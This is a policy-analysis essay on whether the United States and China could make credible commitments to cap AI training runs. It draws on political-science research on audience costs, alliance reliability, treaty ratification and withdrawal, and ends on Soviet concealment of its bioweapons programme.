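Nationalist protests are the best-known case of Chinese leaders exposing themselves to pressure. Jessica Chen Weiss, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy, has argued that allowing them can signal resolve. An anti-foreign protest is dangerous for the party because the crowd may turn against the government, and breaking it up can make leaders look unpatriotic. By letting a protest go ahead, leaders show that conceding would hurt them politically. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities allowed large demonstrations outside the American embassy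 in Beijing. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, they prevented protests, which helped signal that they wanted to settle the dispute.

Protests can make a threat more credible, but they are unlikely to do the same for a promise to restrain AI. Nationalist crowds demand that China stand up to foreigners, so they would be more likely to protest against a cap on training runs than against a violation of it. Preventing a protest may show that the government wants to cooperate now, but it leaves nobody able to punish the leader for changing his mind later.

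Surveys suggest that the Chinese public dislikes broken threats. Takei and colleagues cite three experimental studies in China and one in Russia as evidence that audience costs exist in dictatorships. In one of the Chinese studies, Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that people disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk, even when no action followed. People may judge promises the same way. If so, the loose wording of the current agreements between the United States and China would protect Xi from public disapproval as much as it protects Trump.

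A survey experiment by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down in a crisis with several explanations, including that China is a peaceful nation or that it had accepted United Nations mediation. American respondents were similarly forgiving when a president cited new information. But an American president's critics can dispute the explanation in public, while the Chinese government can censor critics who try to do so.

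The more important audience in China is the party elite, and Xi increasingly controls appointments and the security services, as personalist leaders do. The top leadership chosen in 2022 consisted largely of his allies, including his former chief of staff, Ding Xuexiang. Wang Xiaohong, who became minister of public security the same year, had worked under Xi in Fujian province decades earlier. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the country's most senior generals, who had also been considered close to Xi.

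The purges may show that Xi can remove anyone he likes, or that he fears opposition even among people he promoted. Even if he does face real opposition, foreign governments cannot see it well enough to rely on it, so China would still fail Weeks's condition that outsiders can see the leader's vulnerability.

China also has features that pure personalist regimes lack. The Central Committee formally elects the party leader, and many officials could expect to continue their careers under someone else. However, Weeks counted regimes that mixed party and personal rule as personalist because their leaders usually control appointments and the security services. China could therefore move into the group with weak elite constraints while the party still governs. It has probably moved in that direction since 2012, though nobody will know how far unless Xi's colleagues try to restrain him.

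### Are American presidents becoming harder to punish?

Elite constraints on leaders have weakened in China, but they have also weakened in the United States, which makes the American advantage less clear. Some political scientists argue that American constraints have eroded so much that the country now has, in effect, the foreign policy of a personalist regime. In their account, the erosion began well before Trump. Voters no longer share the same news sources, so a president can speak to supporters without reaching anyone else. Partisan voters stand by a president of their own party whatever he does. And after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave presidents broad powers over military force and surveillance that proved very hard to take back.

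More recent events have weakened the formal means of punishing American presidents. In 2021 the House impeached Trump over the attack on the Capitol, but the Senate acquitted him. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. Trump's advisers in his second term have also been more loyal than those in his first, some of whom restrained him.

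Polarisation also makes it harder for the opposition to inform a rival. Suppose the opposition objects to almost everything the president does, and so endorses only 10% of genuine threats and 5% of bluffs. If it refuses to endorse a threat, the chance that the threat is genuine falls only from 50% to 49%, compared with 22% in the earlier example. An endorsement would still raise the chance to 67%, but endorsements would be rare. Similarly, a rival would learn little from an opposition's accusation that the president had broken an AI agreement if the opposition made such accusations constantly.

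Americans can still remove a president, which limits the comparison with personalist regimes. Voters and opposition politicians can organise openly, and a senator who criticises the president risks losing a primary election rather than going to prison. This makes it far easier to coordinate against a leader in the United States than in China. But too few Americans may want to do so over a broken AI promise, especially if their own party's president broke it.

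Foreign governments must also be able to judge which constraints still work. New democracies did badly in Weeks's data because outsiders could not tell whether their leaders would follow the rules. The United States is an old democracy, but its courts and politicians now disagree about the limits of presidential power. If Chinese officials cannot tell which limits would hold, they may rely on none of them.

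## Which governments have kept their international agreements?

Foreign officials who cannot judge another government's institutions can still look at its record of keeping agreements. Political scientists have compiled such records for hundreds of agreements, mostly military alliances. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between two democracies lasted longer than alliances between two non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. Many political scientists had expected democracies to do badly, because public opinion shifts and elections bring in new leaders.

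Any agreement between the United States and China would be mixed, so the result for mixed alliances is the relevant one. Gaubatz found an advantage only when both allies were democracies.

### How alliances end

An alliance's length doesn't show whether its members kept their commitments. One alliance may last twenty years and end in betrayal, while another may end on schedule after three because the allies have defeated their enemy. Leeds and Savun (2006), in a draft of *Premature Alliance Termination*, therefore recorded how alliances ended as well as when. They covered 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989.

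| How the alliance ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A member violated it or abandoned it early | 105 |
| The members agreed to replace it with different obligations | 75 |
| It ran its full term | 47 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 |
| It was still in force in 2001, or continued under a new treaty with the same obligations | 44 |

Duration is a poor measure of reliability, because the alliances that ran their full term had the shortest average life of all. The risk of violation is a better measure, and democracies also did well on it. At any given time, the risk that an alliance would end in violation was 55% lower when its members were democracies.

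The 55% figure is less informative about alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy. These mixed alliances made up 29% of the total, and only 7% (about 20 cases) joined two democracies. Leeds and Savun counted the democracies in each alliance as zero, one or two, and their model assumes that the second lowers the risk by the same proportion as the first. If the 55% describes the step from none to two, the risk for a mixed alliance would be about 33% lower than for an alliance with no democracies. This estimate comes from the model's assumption rather than a direct comparison of mixed alliances with the rest. The data also do not record which member broke an alliance, because each usually blames the other.

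Two rules for compiling the data limit what they can show about AI. An alliance counted as intact if both governments said it was still in force, even when there were apparent violations, so secret cheating could easily go unrecorded. Leeds and Savun also left out pacts that contained only a promise not to attack, on the grounds that these require no active cooperation. A promise not to train a very large AI model is more like those pacts than like a promise to defend an ally.

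### Signing, fighting and complying

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances in wartime differ more sharply. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Ned Sabrosky found that they had done so only 27% of the time. Twenty years later Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked what each treaty required and put the figure at about 75%. Their figure was higher because many states that seemed to have broken their alliances had never promised to fight in that particular war.

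The same problem affects comparisons between regimes. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies than other states, because governments change, organised interests can capture policy, and most voters have little reason to follow foreign commitments closely. They argued that democracies sign formal alliances partly because their informal assurances are weak, so having many treaties does not show that a state is dependable. They also found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to the aid of an ally at war. But Leeds had examined the specific terms of each treaty in 2003 and found that non-democracies were more likely to violate their obligations in wartime. Leeds found the same of great powers, which is discouraging for an agreement between the two largest.

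Both findings could be true if democracies promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, examined alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that those among democracies were more likely to require only consultation in a crisis. When democracies did promise to defend one another, they were more likely to limit the circumstances in which the promise applied. In the 1954 treaty for the defence of Southeast Asia, for example, the United States promised to fight only against "communist aggression", so it had no duty to help Pakistan, another member, in a war with India. A democracy that stays out of such a war looks unreliable to someone who counts only which allies fought, even though it has kept to the treaty.

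Signing an agreement is different from keeping it. *Why democracies cooperate more* models how leaders weigh elections against interest groups, and concludes that democracies are more likely to enter trade agreements. But *Cooperative Autocracies* (2018) found that treaties protecting foreign investors help autocrats stay in office more than they help democratic leaders, because the treaties reassure investors more when an autocrat signs. An autocrat whose informal promises others don't trust may have the most to gain from a formal one. Neither finding shows which governments would keep an agreement that had become inconvenient.

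Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments were more likely to keep this promise when others in their region did. Respect for the rule of law predicted compliance better than how democratic a government was. If that holds more widely, independent courts may matter more than competitive elections. China would still be at a disadvantage, but an elected American government that ignored its courts would lose much of its advantage.

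### When new leaders inherit old promises

The worry about elections is easiest to test when a new leader depends on different supporters from the last one. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) compares such changes with the outcomes of two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. These changes were associated with decisions to abandon alliances early in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

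Democracies change leaders more often, but each change seems to do less damage. A move from a Republican to a Democratic president is the sort of change in supporters that the study was about. A change from one Chinese leader to another chosen by the same party elite might not be, so Xi's eventual successor could inherit his promises without much disruption. The danger for China would be a succession that brought a rival group to power, which would happen rarely but might undo a great deal.

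The best statistical evidence against the claim that democratic governments cannot bind their successors covers only alliances, which often have support in both parties. Later research found that democracies were similarly steady in their United Nations votes and economic sanctions. In trade, however, new leaders with different supporters changed policy in democracies and non-democracies alike. A cap on AI training would be a security measure that also restricted a very profitable industry, so it isn't clear whether it would follow the pattern for alliances or the one for trade. The alliance data also end in 2001, before several of the American treaty withdrawals that most worry other governments.

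### Why mixed pairs have trouble cooperating

In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) offers an explanation for why a democracy paired with an autocracy might do worse than two democracies or two autocracies. Democratic leaders find it hard to reverse a policy, which makes their promises more believable. But they also find it hard to adjust when the other side breaks its promise, and they suffer more at home when a policy fails. Autocratic leaders' promises are less believable, but these leaders can cope better when an agreement disappoints them.

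An example with invented numbers shows how these differences combine. Suppose successful cooperation is worth 3 to any government, but if the partner cheats, a democracy loses 6 and an autocracy loses 1. A democracy should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to comply, while the threshold for an autocracy is only one quarter. Suppose also that everyone expects a democracy to comply with probability 0.8 and an autocracy with probability 0.5.

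- Two democracies cooperate, because 0.8 is above two thirds.
- Two autocracies cooperate, because 0.5 is above one quarter.
- A mixed pair fails, because the democracy needs two thirds and its partner offers 0.5.

The autocracy would have cooperated, but the democracy feared being cheated. If the agreement let the democracy respond quickly to cheating and cut its loss from 6 to 2, it would need only a 0.4 probability that the autocracy would comply, and the mixed pair would cooperate too.

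Leeds found that, as this reasoning predicts, pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies cooperated more readily than mixed pairs. A companion article, *Beneath the Surface* (Davis and Leeds, 1999), examined the whole range of friendly and hostile acts between states from 1953 to 1978 and concluded that the absence of war between democracies was only the most visible effect of domestic institutions. But many mixed pairs belonged to opposing Cold War blocs in those years, so it is hard to know how much of their difficulty cooperating came from having different institutions and how much from being enemies. Even enemies sometimes cooperated, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

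How well a mixed pair does may also depend on the kind of autocracy in it. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued in 2014 that autocracies are better partners when their leaders answer to someone, cannot change policy easily and reveal more about what they are doing. Using events extracted by computer from news reports, they found that party-based autocracies cooperated more than personalist ones. Perry (2021) similarly found in *Credible Autocracies* that two regimes dominated by parties come into armed conflict about as rarely as two democracies do. Both results fit Weeks's argument about party elites. But news reports of cooperation include visits and friendly statements, which require little of a government, and two governments can avoid fighting without keeping any particular agreement. The findings are also less reassuring the further China has moved towards personalist rule.

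In *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) doubt that institutions explain much of the record. Many democracies are in peaceful regions, where allies seldom have to do anything difficult. In a 2019 draft, they modelled regime type and the surrounding political environment together, using data on alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001. They found that reliability depended on the environment, not regime type. Alliances meant to deter an attack, which cluster in dangerous places, were particularly unreliable.

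Holding a region's peacefulness constant seems to pose the most serious challenge to the democratic advantage, though it may overcorrect. If democracy helps make a region peaceful, this control hides part of democracy's effect. But that effect would be little help to two governments that are already rivals.

### Who chose to sign?

All these records are also subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because governments choose which agreements to join. In a hypothetical case, 20 governments consider a treaty against very large AI training runs. Ten have no plans for such runs, and nine of them sign. The other ten do have plans, and only one signs. Every government then does what it had already intended. Nine of the ten signatories stay below the limit, compared with one of the ten that refused, so the treaty appears to raise compliance from 10% to 90% even though it changed no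 government's behavior.

Selection can also create a false difference between regimes. In a hypothetical group of 100 democracies and 100 autocracies, half of each want to do what a treaty forbids and will do it whether or not they sign. The other half all sign. Among the governments that want to do what the treaty forbids, 5 democracies and 30 autocracies sign. The compliance rate is then 50 out of 55, or 91%, for democracies and 50 out of 80, or 63%, for autocracies. The rates differ even though a democracy that is tempted to cheat is no more likely to comply than an autocracy that is.

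Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders are choosy about which agreements they sign because they expect to be penalized for breaking them. This choosiness, which makes the penalty hard to measure, would then also be evidence that the penalty exists, and a rival could learn more from the signature of a government that signs carefully. But leaders may have other reasons for caution, such as doubts about what their legislature will accept.

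Researchers disagree about how much selection matters. Jana von Stein reanalysed Simmons's monetary data in 2005 and concluded that most of the apparent effect of accepting Article VIII came from differences between the countries that accepted it and those that did not. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing signatories with non-signatories that had been similar beforehand, and still found that the commitment affected behaviour.

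### Deep promises and shallow ones

High compliance may also mean that a treaty requires very little of its members. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in 1996 against scholars who had taken high compliance as evidence that enforcement was unnecessary. They defined the depth of an agreement as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. States usually gain more from cheating on deeper agreements, so deterring them takes a larger punishment.

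The compliance condition from the first section gives the same result. A government complies if the chance of timely detection is above G / (G + C), where G is the gain from cheating and C is the penalty for being caught. If C is 50, a government will keep a shallow promise with G = 10 when the chance of detection is above 0.17, but a deep one with G = 200 only when it is above 0.8. Suppose democratic institutions raise C from 50 to 70. If G were 1,000, because the violator expected a decisive lead in AI, the required probability would fall only from 0.95 to 0.93. A domestic penalty that improves compliance with an ordinary treaty may hardly affect compliance with a very deep one, unless foreign penalties grow with the stakes.

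The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that a security treaty can change what states do, rather than only record what they already intended. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than non-members that seemed to have similar preferences. They estimated those preferences from states' records of joining other treaties, to address sceptics' objection that most members never wanted the bomb. The method depends on how well those records reveal a state's private wishes about the bomb, but the result makes it hard to argue that members held back only because the states that joined were those that didn't want nuclear weapons.

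The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is of limited use as a precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Members without nuclear weapons accept international inspections, so the treaty's effect does not come from promises alone. Both countries also joined as recognised nuclear powers, so they kept their arsenals while other members gave up the right to build one. Under an AI restraint commitment, by contrast, the two countries leading in AI would have to limit themselves.

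Their relative power would also be changing while they did so. Leeds and Savun found that the risk of an alliance ending early, by violation or renegotiation, was 88% higher when either ally's share of world power had shifted by more than 10% since signing. Advances in AI could produce shifts of that size, and a cap that suited both governments when they signed might suit only one of them three years later.

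Some features of an agreement were associated with better outcomes regardless of the members' regimes. Alliances that also covered non-military matters were 62% less likely to end in violation, presumably because a violator had more to lose. The United States and China held their September 2026 dialogue on AI as part of trade talks, so linking an AI agreement to trade would not be hard, though a tariff dispute could then endanger the agreement. Alliances with a fixed term or set conditions for ending were much more likely to end in renegotiation. Because AI changes so quickly, a cap that both sides had to renew every two years might last longer than a permanent one, but each side would also know exactly when the other might be free to race.

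## Does legislative ratification make a commitment last?

A government that wants its promises to outlast it can ask the legislature to approve them. Ratification is the formal approval that legally binds a state to a treaty. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures, and particularly their open proceedings, make a country's promises more believable, so a dictator's ability to ignore the legislature is not an advantage.

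A legislature could make a commitment last in several ways. Its vote shows how much support the commitment has outside the president's circle, and so how likely the next government is to keep it. Members who have seen the classified evidence can vouch for the commitment to colleagues who haven't. The legislature can also write the commitment into domestic law, which a later president cannot repeal alone.

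Presidents can make many agreements without the Senate, so it is puzzling that they ever seek its approval. *The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2003) explains this choice as a costly signal, an act that an insincere government would be unwilling to perform. A president who expected to break a promise would have little reason to spend months seeking senators' votes for it.

### The price of a hawk's endorsement

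Senators have much the same problem as a foreign government, since they must judge a promise while knowing less than the president who made it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, model this problem for arms control. In the model, each politician wants to spend less on the military but also wants the country to do well against its rival. The value of an outcome to a politician is

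(1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

where m is the share of resources that the country spends on its military, r is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about the competition. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one. Suppose both countries spend 0.25, and a treaty would require each to cut to 0.15. These invented numbers give the following values:

| | Dovish president (g = 0.6) | Hawkish senator (g = 2) |
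|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| Both countries cut | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| Only the United States cuts | 1.075 | 1.60 |

The president wants to cut spending anyway, so he would sign even if he knew the rival would cheat. The senator wants the treaty only if she thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to comply, and she can learn nothing about that from the president's signature. A president who shared her views would sign only if he expected the rival to comply, so she would find his signature reassuring. This is the reasoning behind the saying that only Richard Nixon, a famous anti-communist, could go to China.

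Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can also get a treaty ratified, but has to spend more to do it. Some hawkish senators specialise in defence and can judge whether a treaty is safe. The president can win their endorsement with extra military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, and other senators will follow. The endorsement is informative even if everyone knows about the deal, because a hawk would demand far more spending to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break. Kreps and colleagues call this extra spending a ratification premium.

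They compare two pairs of treaties. In 1972 the Senate approved Nixon's agreements with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2. Nixon had promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Jimmy Carter, whom many senators considered a dove, needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, for the next treaty, SALT II. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and Carter had asked for 3%. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4%. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and no feasible concession could then have saved the treaty.

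The second, more recent pair is George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia and Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010, which made broadly similar cuts. The Senate approved Bush's treaty unanimously, although the treaty relied on an older agreement for inspections. For New START, Obama had to promise $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Jon Kyl, the Republican the White House had courted most, still withdrew his support, and Bob Corker endorsed the treaty instead. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. New START expired in February 2026, but the modernisation continues.

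Four treaties are a small sample, and they differed in more than the president who signed them. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START had a new inspection system that senators could dispute. The Senate had also become more partisan. In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves like a sincere hawk, so polarisation raises the premium and gives presidents more reason to avoid the Senate altogether.

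### How presidents enter and leave agreements

An American president has four main ways to make a promise to another government. The table draws mostly on *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress.

| Form | To enter | To leave |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, then ratification by the president | In practice, the president alone, after any notice the treaty requires |
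| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, before or after the negotiation | Presidents claim they can leave alone unless a statute restricts them |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, on a subject within the president's own powers | The president alone |
| Political statement | The president or other officials, with no legal obligation | The president alone, at any time |

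The Constitution has no procedure for leaving a treaty, so the easy exit from Senate treaties comes from practice. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually asked Congress or the Senate for approval, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. They began to act alone more often in the twentieth century, and this became normal under Franklin Roosevelt. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. China benefited from Carter's decision, which was part of recognising the government in Beijing, but the same presidential power now makes American promises to China less secure.

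Some lawyers think the courts could still limit a president's power to withdraw from international agreements unilaterally. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that *Goldwater* did not settle the question and that a court could now decide it. Law professor Harold Koh has proposed that leaving an agreement should require as much approval as entering it. But *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel 2026) points out that the courts have not adopted his rule.

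Congress has passed statutes to restrict presidents from withdrawing from treaties. In 2019 it required four months' notice before the United States could begin to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Justice Department said the delay interfered with the president's exclusive authority, and the country left in 2020. Since 2023, a statute has forbidden presidents to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but it is unclear whether a court would enforce it.

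### Do treaties last longer?

Scholars disagree about which form of agreement is the most reliable. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), the law professor Oona Hathaway favoured congressional-executive agreements, arguing that courts and officials are more likely to enforce them and that they may be harder for one branch of government to undo. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which examined 7,966 American agreements in force at some point between 1982 and 2012, found evidence for Senate treaties instead. A typical executive agreement had an estimated 50% chance of ending during that period, against 15% for a comparable treaty. Most of the executive agreements probably had some authorisation from Congress, and the difference remained when Nyarko excluded the 10% of them that ended soonest, in case presidents had made those alone.

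If treaties last because they are costly signals, the difference should be greatest when a president has little support in the Senate. Nyarko's estimates suggest that treaties were 73% less likely to end at any given time when that support was weak, and 69% less likely when it was strong. Nyarko treated this very small change as preliminary evidence.

A more basic objection is that duration is as poor a measure of reliability here as it was for alliances. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, criticised Nyarko for ignoring how long governments intended their agreements to last. The United States made four food aid agreements with Taiwan between the 1950s and 1967, each for different goods and quantities. Nyarko's method would count the end of such an agreement as a failure, although the two governments went on cooperating. In Koremenos's own sample of 76 American agreements,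 executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term, and they tended to cover subjects whose future was harder to predict.

A permanent agreement may also demand very little. Koremenos argues that the United States accepted many permanent human rights treaties because they hardly required it to change its behaviour. Nyarko's result therefore doesn't show that the same AI agreement would last three times as long if the Senate approved it. A promise to limit AI for two years and then renegotiate might count as short-lived in his data but be very demanding while it lasted.

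### What happened when presidents left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of Nixon's 1972 agreements, limited missile defences. The Senate approved it almost unanimously, and it lasted thirty years. In December 2001 Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. A group of House members sued, and in 2002 a federal court dismissed the case as a political question. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said at the time that the withdrawal was a mistake but not a threat to Russia. By 2018 he was citing it as a reason for building new nuclear weapons.

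George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lawfully and openly rather than cheating on it. But the Senate that approved the treaty in 1972 could not bind a president who took office 29 years later. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the Bush administration wanted defences against smaller states with missiles.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers never had comparable support. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Obama treated the deal as a political commitment because he had no prospect of winning two thirds of the Senate. Fifty-eight of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution against it. Months before the negotiators finished, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel an agreement of this kind. Donald Trump did so in May 2018,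 although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later.

Legal form alone does not explain why the missile treaty lasted ten times as long as the American commitment to Iran. Obama avoided the Senate because so many senators opposed the deal, and the same opposition made a reversal likely. Even if he had somehow won a treaty vote by promising enough military spending, Trump would have had the same objections in 2018 and could still have left. Iran's leaders lacked evidence that both American parties wanted the deal, and they knew from the letter that one didn't.

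The United States has reversed itself most often on climate. Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, Trump took the country out, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump began to leave again on his first day back in office in 2025. In January 2026 Trump also announced an exit from the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously. No other country has ever left it. Ratification seems to have helped for a while, since the United States stayed in the convention throughout Trump's first term but left the Paris Agreement. But even a unanimous vote does not seem to keep the country in a treaty once one party changes its mind.

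The Senate's 1992 vote may still make it easier for the United States to return. Nevitt and Patel argue that a future president could rely on that vote to rejoin both climate agreements within 120 days of taking office. Rejoining would help the climate, but being able to return so easily also means that other governments must expect American policy to change in either direction after an election.

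Autocrats have cited Libya as a warning against disarmament deals with the West. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Western governments ended his isolation. During an uprising in 2011, NATO aircraft bombed his forces and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament bargain had been a way of making Libya defenceless, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar conclusion.

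These statements were also convenient for North Korea, which had tested two nuclear weapons by then and had no plans to give up its arsenal. The United States had not promised to protect Gaddafi from a rebellion, so Senate ratification would have made no difference. But the lesson is still relevant to AI, because a government that gives up a capability has to trust its rival on matters the agreement does not mention.

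### What a vote adds in China

China has stricter rules on paper for leaving treaties than the United States. Its constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a group of about 170 legislators, the power to approve and end important treaties. A Chinese leader therefore formally needs the committee's consent to leave such a treaty, which is close to what Koh wants for American presidents. The State Council can approve less important agreements itself.

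But the Communist Party controls the Standing Committee, which has very rarely rejected anything the leadership wanted. In 1999 a bill on fuel taxes fell one vote short, and the committee passed it six months later. If the committee would approve 99% of the treaties the leadership means to keep and 99% of those it does not, a foreign government could learn nothing about the leadership's intentions from its approval.

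A refusal to ratify is more informative, though foreigners may struggle to interpret it. China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Standing Committee has never approved it. The US Senate rejected the same treaty in 1999, and *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) attributes the defeat largely to the difficulty of building a two-thirds coalition. The American debate and vote count, 48 for and 51 against, were public, but outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese leaders are waiting for the United States or want to keep the option of testing.

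One-party leaders may also make political sacrifices for an agreement, but they have trouble proving it. *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) mentions a Soviet claim that Leonid Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to reach an arms control accord with the United States in 1974. Soviet officials used it to explain why Brezhnev could not easily accept the different terms that Carter proposed in 1977. The claim may have been true, but the Americans could not check it, whereas Soviet diplomats could read in the *Washington Post* what Nunn wanted from Carter.

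The better argument for China is that it doesn't need ratification, because its leaders don't face elections. Carter's proposal set aside a nearly complete agreement he had inherited from his predecessor, a kind of disruption that a Chinese government would seldom face at home. China has said since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and every leader from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping has kept that policy even though no treaty requires it. Many American officials still doubt the promise, partly because they can't verify what China would do in a war.

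Continuity of government also fails to protect a commitment if the leadership's interests change. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, which both countries ratified, China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years after 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the treaty was a historical document with no practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that greatly reduced the city's freedoms. The same party had governed China throughout. China says it has kept its obligations, but Britain has considered it in continuous breach since 2021. Foreigners know roughly when an election might change American policy, but Chinese policy may change without warning.

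### An AI treaty in the Senate

The United States has already reversed one AI policy that Congress had not passed into law. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the largest AI models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. The order was domestic policy, so revoking it broke no promise to China. But if the two countries had used those company reports to check an agreed cap on training runs, revoking the order would have immediately removed much of the American evidence.

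The 2026 understandings between the United States and China have an equally weak legal form. The governments issued separate statements after the September summit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, an Associated Press report (Wu, 2026), described the Chinese foreign ministry's statement as one page long and light on details. Neither legislature has voted on the AI channel or dialogue, and either leader could abandon them without breaking a law. This legal form may be reasonable for an arrangement to talk, but it would be a poor basis for a cap that one side feared the other would drop.

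A Senate vote would improve on this mainly by showing that both parties supported the cap. Suppose each of the next two presidential elections has a 40% chance of producing a president who wants to leave. The agreement then has a 36% chance of surviving both. If broad support lowers the risk to 10% each time, the chance of survival rises to 81%. The vote would not cause all of that improvement, since the support has to exist already, but it would let Chinese officials see how much support there was and which senators had staked their reputations on the agreement.

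Senators could also demand better terms before they approved a treaty, such as stronger inspections or a longer notice period. Congress could pass laws to make American companies comply, and a new president could not repeal them. Mulligan explains that some treaty provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes such laws, and that in domestic law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. A simple majority in each house, with the president's signature, could therefore override the domestic effect of a treaty that two thirds of the Senate had approved.

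Legislative approval would not stop a president from leaving the treaty after giving notice. This matters less if the notice period is long enough, because the rival can begin its own preparations the day notice is given. But six months' notice would help little if the departing government had already built the data centres and needed only weeks to start a forbidden training run. Approval also would not stop a president from staying in the treaty but enforcing it badly.

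Concessions made to win ratification could also weaken an AI treaty. Hawkish senators might ask for more military AI or more government data centres outside the agreement. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised extra defence spending, but Beijing would have more reason to object because chips bought for a permitted project could later train a forbidden model.

If Kreps and colleagues are right, Trump could probably win approval for an AI treaty with fewer concessions than a Democrat would need. Because he has been reluctant to add guardrails, his signature would suggest to sceptical senators that the deal was safe. Democrats who favour AI limits would have little reason to oppose it. He has instead relied on understandings that his successor could drop on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

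## How have closed states hidden arms control violations, and how were they caught?

The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it in secret, whereas American presidents have generally left arms control treaties in public, after giving notice. The convention forbids countries to develop, make or keep germ weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. It provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

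### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

Soviet leaders decided to expand their germ weapons programme between 1969 and 1971, just before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that party leaders would pay nothing for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several scientists from the programme said he had no personal interest in germ warfare. A rival studying Soviet military strategy would have been unlikely to guess that a scientist's search for funding helped cause the violation.

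In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Many of its plants made medicines and veterinary products, which gave them an innocent reason to own fermenters. According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), the whole Soviet bioweapons programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities, including roughly 30,000 who worked for Biopreparat. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Very few of the programme's staff knew its full extent. Newly cleared scientists were told that they were defending the country against American germ weapons, and only those with a higher clearance learned that the Soviet weapons were for attack.

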